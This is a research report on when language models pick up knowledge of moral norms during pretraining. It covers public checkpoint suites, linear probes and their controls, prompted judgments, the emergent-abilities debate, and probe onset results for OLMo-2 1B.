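# When Language Models Acquire Knowledge of Moral Norms: Evidence from Pretraining Checkpoints and Model Sizes

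## Pretraining, saved checkpoints and what counts as moral knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text, mostly web pages. In post-training, they adjust it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Pretraining alone gives the model a good deal of information about which acts people approve of or condemn, because ordinary text is full of praise, blame, advice, court reports and gossip. A few developers publish copies of their models saved at intervals during training, so researchers can study when that information appears and in what order.

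In this report, moral norm knowledge means information in a model that lets it tell conduct people generally approve of from conduct they condemn. Having this knowledge doesn't imply that the model follows the norms. Training text includes both villains in novels and advice columnists, and predicting either well requires some information about the norms.

### How pretraining works

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, over and over. Software first splits the text into these pieces, called tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, count 3.9 trillion tokens and about 3.5 trillion words in one body of pretraining text. The model receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the text runs "He stole the old woman's" and continues with "purse", the training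 software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give "purse" a higher probability in that position. Nobody labels the theft as wrong. The model learns about theft only insofar as the information helps it predict later words like "arrested" or "ashamed".

Training changes the model's weights in a series of updates called steps. In each step, the software runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error of its predictions and shifts all the weights slightly. Progress through a training run is measured in steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular step.

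The model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token in the text and passes a revised list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, are different for every text, while the weights stay fixed between updates. Activations matter here because they can carry information that never appears in the model's output. The densest measurements of early moral knowledge come from OLMo-2 1B, a model with roughly one billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, lists 16 layers, with 2,048 activations per token in each layer.

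A base model has gone through pretraining only. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. A chat model has also gone through post-training. Ai2 post-trained OLMo-2 first on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

The distinction between the two is not sharp, because after the main stage of pretraining Ai2 runs a short mid-training stage on selected material that includes instruction data (requests paired with good responses). OLMo-2 1B gets 50 billion tokens of mid-training after 4 trillion of ordinary pretraining. A finished base model has therefore already trained on some questions and answers, so checkpoints from the main stage are better evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text.

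### The open suites

Most developers who release a model release only the finished weights, which don't show the order in which the model learned things. Five model families also include checkpoints saved during pretraining.

The research group EleutherAI built Pythia, the oldest of the five, expressly for studying training and scale (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). All eight went through the same data in the same order, so a difference between two sizes at the same step cannot come from the text. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a curated English collection, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates, which makes 16 models. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Depth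 does not rise steadily with size, which makes layer-by-layer work awkward. For example, the 410-million model has 24 layers and the 1-billion model has 16.

OLMo-2 is larger and was trained on far more text. Walsh and colleagues report that, including mid-training, the 7B (7 billion parameter) model was trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, the 13B on 5.6 trillion and the 32B on 6.6 trillion. The 1B model was trained on about as many as the 7B. The final 1B model comes from a single run, but Ai2 made the final 7B, 13B and 32B models by averaging the weights of several mid-training runs, so those three do not lie on any single training trajectory.

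Ai2 later produced a much denser set of checkpoints for the start of that 1B run. According to Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, these 37 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000, come from a second run with the same architecture and starting weights. The second run differs slightly from the original because large training jobs are not perfectly repeatable. The card lists only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 as common to both releases. Anyone who extends the dense early curve with later checkpoints from the original release is combining data from two different runs.

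*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to OLMo-2, with 7B and 32B models and every intermediate checkpoint public. OLMo-3's mid-training data include worked reasoning traces as well as instructions, so the distinction between main-stage checkpoints and the finished base model matters even more than for OLMo-2.

The other two suites come from outside Ai2. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) released Amber, a single English model with 6.7 billion parameters. They split 1.26 trillion training tokens into 360 equal chunks and published a checkpoint for each, or one about every 3.5 billion tokens. The paper also rounds the total to 1.25 and 1.3 trillion, which explains some of the variation in later citations. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss project that trained 8B and 70B models on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811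 languages. About 40 percent of the data is not in English. The Apertus team filtered out toxic text, which could change how much condemned conduct and how much condemnation the data contains, so Apertus is not a direct replication of the English suites. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) covers a newer version.

| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Tokens in the main pretraining stage | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
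| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 0.30 trillion each | 154 per model |
| OLMo-2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4, 3.9, 5 and 6.06 trillion | Thousands across the family, plus 37 from the early 1B re-run |
| OLMo-3 | 7B, 32B | 5.93 and 5.5 trillion | All intermediate checkpoints |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26 trillion | 360 |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15 trillion each | Intermediate checkpoints for both sizes |

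### From steps to tokens, and to a share of the run

Papers usually date a finding by step number, which means little until one knows how much text goes into a step. The conversion is a multiplication:

tokens so far = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

Each OLMo-2 1B training batch holds 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each step covers 2,097,152 tokens. A thousand steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens, and 36,000 steps cover 75.5 billion. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the study that makes most use of these early checkpoints, gives about 76 billion for 36,000 steps. The labels on Ai2's files also match this arithmetic, with 21 billion tokens at step 10,000 and 294 billion at step 140,000.

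The main stage of OLMo-2 1B lasted 4 trillion tokens, or about 1.9 million steps, so the whole dense early window covers 1.9 percent of it. Reblitz-Richardson gives the finished model's total as about 2.2 trillion tokens, which would make the share 3.4 percent. I use the 4 trillion figure because Walsh and colleagues and Ai2's model card both give it.

The same paper puts the last OLMo-3 7B checkpoint it examines, at step 1,413,814, at about 10 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues report that the full main stage used 5.93 trillion tokens, in batches of 4 million. If "4 million" is shorthand for 4,194,304, a power of two, then 1,413,814 steps come to 5.93 trillion tokens, and the checkpoint is the end of the main stage. Neither slip affects the step numbers or the measurements taken at them, only statements about how far through training something happened.

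By coincidence, a Pythia step also covers 2,097,152 tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048). Step 36,000 therefore comes after the same number of tokens in both suites, but it is a quarter of the way through a Pythia run and under 2 percent of the way through OLMo-2 1B. It isn't obvious whether models should be compared by token count or by share of the run completed. Token count tracks how much text a model has seen, while share of the run tracks the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights and which developers vary on a schedule. In OLMo-2 1B the learning rate rises from zero over the first 2,000 steps, so the earliest updates are unusually small.

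Training steps also can't be converted to tokens at a single rate for Apertus, because the team doubled the batch size partway through. The 8B model trained for 2.6 million steps, and halfway through those steps it had processed about 5.5 trillion tokens, or 36 percent of its training text.

### Three things that go by the name of moral knowledge

Researchers use "moral knowledge" to mean at least three different abilities. One paper could therefore report that it appears at step 1,000 and another that it is still absent at step 100,000, and both could be right.

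A model could *notice that a text concerns morality* without being able to tell good from bad. In Reblitz-Richardson's test set, for example, "She betrayed the woman" concerns morality and "She greeted the woman" does not. A model could separate these sentences just by recognizing morally charged words, and "forgave" is as morally charged as "betrayed".

*Telling right from wrong in context.* Another of Reblitz-Richardson's sentences reads "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today." Its partner replaces "protect" with "humiliate", which changes the motive but not the lie. "Protect" doesn't reliably indicate a good act either, since one can lie to protect a murderer, so a general solution has to combine the word with its context. In another pair, a man gives his last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, and feeding the wealthy one is odd rather than wicked. The moral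 labels in this material often mean only that one version of an act is better than the other.

*Giving a verdict when asked.* The researcher asks a question such as "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary without permission?" and reads the model's answer or compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". To do well, the model must have the relevant information, treat the text as a question and keep to the answer format. Base models often fail because of the format alone. Walsh and colleagues, for example, found that OLMo-2 1B scored barely above chance on general multiple-choice tests before mid-training. A wrong verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. A correct verdict can also result simply from the question's resemblance to a stock phrase such as "stealing is wrong".

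Cutting across all three is the question of which moral topics a test covers. Many researchers borrow a list from moral foundations theory, an account in moral psychology associated with Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham. It sorts moral concerns into six foundations:

- care, against harm
- fairness, against cheating
- loyalty, against betrayal
- authority, against subversion
- sanctity, against degradation
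- liberty, against oppression

Reblitz-Richardson draws 40 sentence pairs from each of six categories, 240 in all, so that the test isn't entirely about violence or theft, and does not claim that models organize morality by these categories. The sentences about context are instead grouped by motive, target, consequence and role, with 50 pairs for each.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an older list of five moral foundations that omits liberty, so its categories don't exactly match those in studies that use six. Sorting examples by foundation also leaves few in each category. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), each foundation has 16 test examples, so one mistake changes a score by more than six percentage points. A gap of that size between fairness and authority, for example, is not evidence of which one a model acquires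 first.

### Three hypotheses and the curves they predict

The simplest hypothesis is that models learn moral distinctions gradually, as they learn other regularities in text. Accuracy on a two-way test would then rise from chance (50 percent) as the model trained on more tokens, quickly at first and then more slowly, with no flat stretch followed by a jump. Accuracy at noticing moral content, judging in context and giving verdicts might end at different levels, but would rise over much the same period.

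Under the stages hypothesis, those curves rise one after another. Charged vocabulary becomes detectable first, while scores on context remain near chance. Context follows, and perhaps verdicts after that. The order should be the same across random seeds and models. Reblitz-Richardson connects this hypothesis with "grokking", a sudden shift from memorizing to generalizing that Power and colleagues described in 2022. But stages require only a fixed order, and abilities could arrive in that order gradually.

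The remaining hypothesis is that moral knowledge grows only as general language competence grows. It doesn't predict the shape of the curve when moral scores are plotted against training tokens. But if moral scores are plotted against a measure of general ability, every checkpoint and model size should fall along one line. It would count against the hypothesis if a moral score rose while grammar and general knowledge stayed the same, or if two models of equal ability had very different moral scores. Testing this requires non-moral comparisons made in the same way, so Reblitz-Richardson includes 210 sentence pairs that differ in sentiment and 210 that differ in grammar.

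The general competence hypothesis is compatible with either of the other hypotheses. For example, if judging an act in context requires working out who did what to whom, then contextual moral judgment would appear when the model learns sentence structure. This would look like a stage and also track general competence.

The apparent shape of a learning curve also depends on the choice of axis and score. On a linear axis covering a 4-trillion-token run, any rise in the first 75 billion tokens looks like a vertical jump, but on a logarithmic axis the same rise may look gradual. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models score at chance on ordinary benchmarks, and the ability then seems to appear suddenly. For small models, they instead track the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This continuous measure can improve well before the model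 starts getting questions right.

Checkpoint spacing also limits which changes can be traced. Amber's checkpoints are 3.5 billion tokens apart, too far to show the shape of a change that ends within the first 2 billion. The early OLMo-2 1B set would show such a change only as a single difference between the starting value and the value at step 1,000. Pythia has ten checkpoints in its first 1.1 billion tokens.

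## How probes and prompts measure moral knowledge

Researchers test a checkpoint for knowledge of moral norms by applying a probe to its activations or by prompting it and examining its output. The two methods can give different results for the same checkpoint. Either method's score can also rise or stay flat for reasons that have little to do with morality.

### A linear probe, step by step

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when people used it to look for things like grammatical categories and sentence length. Reblitz-Richardson follows the same recipe with moral sentences. For one layer of one OLMo-2 1B checkpoint,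 it goes like this:

1. Run each sentence through the frozen model and record the layer's 2,048 activations for every token.
2. Average over the tokens. Each sentence, long or short, becomes one list of 2,048 numbers, h.
3. Set some of the sentence pairs aside for testing, keeping both halves of a pair together.
4. On the remaining pairs, fit a list of 2,048 weights, w, and a single number b, the bias. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. A standard formula turns this score, w·h + b, into a probability that the sentence carries the first of the two labels, and the fitting software adjusts w and b to make the correct labels more probable.
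5. For each test sentence, predict the first label if w·h + b is positive and the second if it is negative. The share of correct predictions is the probe's accuracy.

w and b define a flat boundary in a 2,048-dimensional space, and the probe succeeds if the two kinds of sentence lie mostly on opposite sides of it.

The probe must be tested on held-out pairs because it has so many weights. The set of sentences about context has 160 training pairs, or 320 sentences, and a classifier with 2,049 adjustable numbers can almost always separate 320 points perfectly, even if the labels are random, so accuracy on the training sentences is uninformative. The test set has only 40 pairs, or 80 sentences, so each sentence accounts for 1.25 percentage points of accuracy. At 75 percent accuracy, the standard error from sampling the test sentences alone is about 5 points.

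Averaging over tokens also dilutes the signal the probe uses. OLMo-2 processes text from left to right, so activations before the first changed word are identical in the two halves of a pair. If one half ends in "safe today" and the other in "hurt today", only the activations at the last two words can help the probe distinguish them, and the average mixes these with the activations from all the earlier words.

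Reblitz-Richardson repeats the procedure at all 16 layers of all 37 early checkpoints, for a total of 592 probes for a single set of sentences. Averaging over the layers gives one score per checkpoint, and the onset is the first checkpoint where this average reaches 0.70. The average can miss a distinction that only a few layers encode. If four layers scored 0.95 and the other twelve 0.55, the average would be 0.65 and the checkpoint would not qualify as the onset.

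### Model, probe or vocabulary

A probe meant to detect moral information in a model's activations can score high even if that information is absent. The probe may have learned the labels itself, using the activations only to identify the words. Or the words alone may be enough to predict the labels without a language model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Then they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same probes on those labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorizing them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

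| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one, but it is far better at memorizing random labels. This is a good argument for linear probes, although they also memorize a lot, reaching 71.2 percent accuracy on the random labels.

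Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2 to 96.6) but less selective (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest the first layer's accuracy was higher because word identity is easier to read there. Likewise, if training makes individual words easier to pick out, a moral probe's accuracy could improve between checkpoints without any change in what the model encodes about right and wrong.

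But random labels are not a perfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task does not resemble language, because "love" must always carry the same tag, though it can be a noun or a verb, and the best strategy is to memorize the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the control ranked one probing method as the least selective of those compared, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks, but they now design them around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that might have succeeded just by detecting an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. For a moral probe, the most obvious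 shortcut to control for is vocabulary.

Another remedy is to replace accuracy with a measure of how hard the labels are to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose there are 480 sentences with two possible labels. Without any probe, sending the labels takes 480 bits. With one, the sender transmits a small first batch at one bit per label, and both sides train the same probe on that batch. The sender then encodes the next batch using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, or 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits at p = 0.1. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end:

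total bits = bits for the first batch + the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

Description length stays small if the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, because the probe can learn it from a few examples, but is large if the probe has to memorize the labels, even when its final accuracy is excellent. On ELMo's word vectors, the layer before any context is processed, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random part-of-speech labels than on real ones (96.3 against 93.7 percent). But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Accuracy favored the random labels in eight of ten probe settings, and description length favored them in none.

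Voita and Titov also compared trained models with untrained ones. They replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random numbers, and a probe for parts of speech still reached 95.7 percent accuracy, against 97.8 for the trained model. Description length separated the two much better, at 294 kilobits for the random model and 192 for the trained one. The equivalent for a pretraining run is the checkpoint at step 0, where the word vectors are random as well. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for morally charged words average 0.586 there, above the 0.50 expected by chance, probably because a random network still turns different words into different activations and some words occur in both training and test sentences.

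None of this deals with labels that the vocabulary does predict. Those require a lexical floor, which is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains. Reblitz-Richardson builds one from word counts, giving rarer words more weight and keeping each pair together in either the training set or the test set. If the classifier is wrong more often than right, Reblitz-Richardson flips its predictions before scoring, which can only raise the floor. The floors are 0.86 for morally charged words, 0.80 for sentiment, 0.63 for moral context and 0.59 for grammar. The 0.70 onset threshold is well below the first two, so a probe can pass it for morally charged words while being less accurate than the word-count classifier.

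In a stricter transfer test, the probe is trained on three of Reblitz-Richardson's four types of context sentence (motive, target, consequence and role) and tested on the fourth. The fourth type shares almost no contrast words with the other three, so knowing the training words helps little. On the finished OLMo-2 1B model, probes average 0.848 on the unseen type, while the word-count classifier drops to 0.598.

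That is much better evidence than the point where any curve starts to rise, but the comparison favors the probe more than it appears to. A word-count classifier treats "hurt" and "humiliate" as unrelated, whereas a language model's word vectors tend to place unpleasant words near each other. A probe could learn "unpleasant word, worse act" from the motive sentences and apply it to the consequence sentences without combining a word with its context. This shortcut would fail on some pairs, since "hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy" but giving bread to the hungry stranger is the better act. A fairer baseline would be the same transfer test on the model's word vectors alone.

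Reblitz-Richardson describes, but does not run, three other checks: holding out particular words, paraphrasing the sentences and swapping words adversarially. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the transfer test is stronger than all three combined. This is plausible when the concern is memorized words, but less so for paraphrase, which the paper leaves to future work.

Whatever controls researchers use, a probe only establishes that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it to produce text. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

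### Three ways to read a prompted judgment

Prompting tests the model's output directly. One common way to turn that output into a verdict is to let the model write an answer and then classify it as "wrong", "not wrong" or "neither". Many of a base model's answers may fall under "neither", and the result also depends on how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

A second method compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token after a question, such as the one about reading a friend's diary, without having the model write an answer. This always gives a verdict, even if the probabilities are only 0.002 and 0.001 and the model would almost certainly have written something else. A general bias toward "yes" can also distort the result. Asking the reverse question, whether reading the diary is acceptable, exposes this bias, because a model that always favors "yes"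 will get exactly one of the two questions right.

The third method asks no question. The model scores two complete sentences, and the researcher checks which is more probable. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

When we compare a language model's probabilities for the two sentences in a minimal pair, the probabilities of the words before the first difference cancel out because both sentences share those words. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses this method to test grammar, with pairs like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

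Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences is close to ideal for testing grammar, because people mostly write grammatical sentences. Morality is harder to test this way, because people often write about wrongdoing. A newspaper is more likely to report that a man stole a purse than that he left it alone, so a model may assign the theft sentence a higher probability just because thefts are reported more often. The sentences therefore have to contain the judgment, as in "Reading her diary was wrong" and "Reading her diary was fine". The result then depends partly on how common "wrong" and "fine" are in general. One correction is to subtract each word's log probability after a neutral opening from its log probability in the test sentence.

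### How a question's format can hide knowledge

Hu and Levy compared direct probability measurements with prompts testing the same knowledge in six models, ranging from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to versions of GPT-3.5. In one experiment, the direct measure was whether the model gave "arrow" a higher probability than "interview" after "The archer released the". The indirect measures presented the same choice as a question or an instruction. The direct measure nearly always did at least as well as the indirect ones, and the two agreed less as the prompts became less like plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompt doesn't establish that a model lacks the knowledge. Most of these models had already been trained on instructions, so prompts should, if anything, be harder for base models.

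In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) examined whether demanding test formats hide the abilities of weak models more than those of strong ones. The idea comes from research on children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question. The study covered 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and compared an easier format with a more demanding one for each ability. The easier format was either choosing between fixed answers, rather than producing one, or having the model's probabilities measured directly, rather than answering a question about the text. The gap between formats generally shrank as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

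Hu and Frank also ran the comparison over training, on ten checkpoints of the original OLMo 7B, the predecessor of OLMo-2. The direct score for predicting a passage's last word leveled off quickly, but the score from prompting the model for that word was still rising long afterward. Someone who saw only the prompted scores would conclude that the model gained the ability much later than it did.

In the Pythia models, however, which have open checkpoints, the gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank speculate that Pythia may differ because it was trained on much less text. On the grammar question, where the model had to answer "1" or "2", neither the Pythia nor the OLMo models did appreciably better than chance at any size tested. A flat curve from prompting one of these models is therefore very hard to interpret.

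Training can even split models into those that follow the answer format and those that don't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, replaced some of its final weights with random numbers and trained it further on a mix of news and multiple-choice exam questions. They did this 80 times with different random numbers. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mix, the models fell into two groups. One group scored near zero, far below the 25 percent that guessing would give, because those models didn't produce valid answers. The other scored 25 percent or more.

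If a model starts passing a prompted moral test only late in pretraining, its earlier checkpoints may have lacked the moral knowledge, or they may have failed to understand the questions. One way to tell which is to ask an early checkpoint something it should find easy, such as whether fire is hot, in exactly the same format. If it fails that too, its moral score is weak evidence about its moral knowledge.

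### What scores and thresholds do to a curve

Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises evenly over training, and a grader accepts only an exact five-token answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give the approximation: if each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then an answer of L tokens is right with probability p to the power L. With invented numbers:

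| Success per token | Success on a five-token answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |

The left column rises by 0.1 at each step. The right column rises by 0.05 in the first step and 0.26 in the last, so on a graph the ability seems to improve sharply late on, although nothing sudden happened in the model.

Even with one-token answers, accuracy can jump suddenly while the model improves gradually. If the probability of the correct option, out of two, rises gradually from 0.45 to 0.55 on every question, accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such accuracy as the chance that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. It recommends that, before claiming a sudden change, researchers use the continuous score if possible, separate easy items from hard ones, vary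 the prompts and look for internal measures that change earlier.

Probe accuracy is also a thresholded score, since only the sign of w·h + b counts. Once nearly every sentence is on the correct side of the boundary, accuracy stops changing, even if the sentences keep moving away from the boundary or back toward it. Reblitz-Richardson's critical noise, the amount of random noise needed to break a probe, is an attempt to measure these later changes.

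Measuring onsets requires a second threshold. For example, suppose two hypothetical curves start at 0.50, and one levels off at 0.95 and the other at 0.75. A threshold of 0.70 is 44 percent of the way up the first curve (0.20 of a 0.45 climb) but 80 percent of the way up the second (0.20 of a 0.25 climb).

Measuring onset with a fixed threshold can make one ability seem to emerge after another even when both develop at the same pace. Suppose each curve approaches its own ceiling at the same rate, with 37 percent of the remaining distance left after every 2,000 steps. If the first curve crosses 0.70 at about step 1,200 and the second at about step 3,200, checkpoints every 1,000 steps would put the onsets at 2,000 and 4,000. Yet both curves are halfway to their ceilings at about step 1,400.

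The invented ceilings are close to the real ones for Reblitz-Richardson's probes, which level off at 0.96 for charged words and 0.77 for context. Finding a halfway point requires knowing where the curve levels off, and noise can easily hide it when the climb is small. But halfway points at least compare the same stage of each curve.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued publicly about how scoring methods affect the performance curves of larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 scored near zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, until it reached 68 billion. Wei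 and colleagues expected better data to lower these sizes. They also noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six of the tasks, the models' loss (the error of their predicted probabilities) improved while their scores were still close to random. But they thought scoring couldn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to match exactly.

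Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, were scored by exact match or by whether the correct option was the most probable, and both scores are all-or-nothing. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, progress became smooth. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. LaMDA's jumps also disappeared under a score based on the probabilities it gave to the options.

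Later work partly supports both sides. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved smoothly from the beginning. On the other four, which covered exams and math problems, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The two exam tests still showed this pattern when Du and colleagues used a continuous score, the probability of the correct answer. Another continuous score started improving earlier, though they argue that it can do so without any real gain on the task. The 2.2 figure applies only to their mix of training text and their tokenizer. The more interesting result for moral knowledge is that models of different sizes with the same loss had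 about the same scores, as the general competence hypothesis would predict.

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found that average performance at first stayed flat as models grew because they got better at easy questions and worse at hard ones. Performance on easy questions later declined before improving for good, and that final improvement produced the apparent jump. An average score over obvious wrongs and hard dilemmas could hide opposite trends in the same way.

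*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in a single training run. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that some reported jumps become gradual when measured with continuous scores, but others remain.

Zhao and colleagues' finding is probably the most problematic for research on checkpoints. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed among models of the same size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, most models either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and this split remained under a continuous score. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore have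 seen a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed.

The closely spaced early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B all come from one training run. Reblitz-Richardson averages the results on moral context over four seeds, but those seeds only change which sentence pairs go into the test set. Variation across them gives some idea of how much the results depend on the choice of sentences, but not of whether a second model, trained from different starting weights, would acquire the same distinctions in the same order.

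## When probes first detect moral distinctions

In June 2026, Reblitz-Richardson published probe results for all 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. Probes could distinguish morally charged sentences from neutral ones by step 1,000, and could distinguish the better version of an act from the worse one by about step 5,000. This order is probably real, but the size of the gap between the two steps depends heavily on the choice of test sentences and on the 0.70 threshold for detection.

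### Four sets of sentences

Reblitz-Richardson used the same probing procedure on four sets of minimal pairs, so that any difference between the curves should come from the sentences.

| Set | Example contrast | Onset (step) | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman" | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
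| Sentiment | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Moral context | lied to "protect" / lied to "humiliate" her brother | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Grammar | "She handed the finished report" / "She handed finished the report" | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The moral-word pairs come from a pool of 1,200. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the candidates from handwritten examples, and a language model helped filter out pairs whose neutral half carried some moral content. Reblitz-Richardson curated the 200 context pairs by hand. The two halves of each context pair share at least 60 percent of their content words, and neither contains any of 47 strongly charged words such as "murder" or "torture". The context pairs needed about five rounds of rewriting before their halves met the overlap rule while still differing in moral meaning.

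All four onsets are very early. Step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent of the main pretraining stage, and step 6,000 after 12.6 billion, or 0.3 percent. Some other abilities take far longer in the same model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests six OLMo-2 1B checkpoints on prompts that pair items with labels. At the first checkpoint, step 10,000, the model already copies a label that has appeared twice. But it also copies a label when none has repeated, and it doesn't learn to stop doing so until somewhere between 315 and 839 billion tokens.

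The onset for moral context is much less certain than the table suggests. Reblitz-Richardson ran that probe with four random seeds, and the onsets were steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The average of the four curves crosses the threshold at step 5,000, where it is 0.709 with a standard deviation of 0.025. The other three sets have one seed each. Reblitz-Richardson describes the context curve as always falling between sentiment and grammar, but two of the four seeds reach 0.70 a thousand steps after grammar does. The data therefore support the claim that probes detect moral words before moral context, but not the claim that they detect moral context before grammar.

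### Moral or neutral, right or wrong

The moral-word probe only has to detect that a sentence concerns morality, and a single charged word is enough evidence for that. The context probe has to identify moral valence (whether an act is right or wrong) from a word in its context. Either difference, in the label or in the evidence, could explain why the second result comes at step 5,000 and the first at step 1,000. Pairs like "She betrayed the woman" and "She forgave the woman" would separate the two explanations because they test valence from single words, but the study has no such set. Its nearest equivalent is sentiment, where the probe distinguishes good from bad adjectives and passes the threshold at step 2,000. I would guess that moral valence carried by a single word is also readable by about then, which would make context the main source of the delay.

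The moral-word probe may not detect morality. Betrayal is more upsetting than greeting someone, so a probe could succeed by detecting emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson's follow-up paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, partly addresses this by training a separate probe for each of the six moral foundations and treating each probe's weights as a direction in activation space. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). In the finished OLMo-2 1B, the six moral directions have an average similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral directions built in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammar, tense, number and topic.

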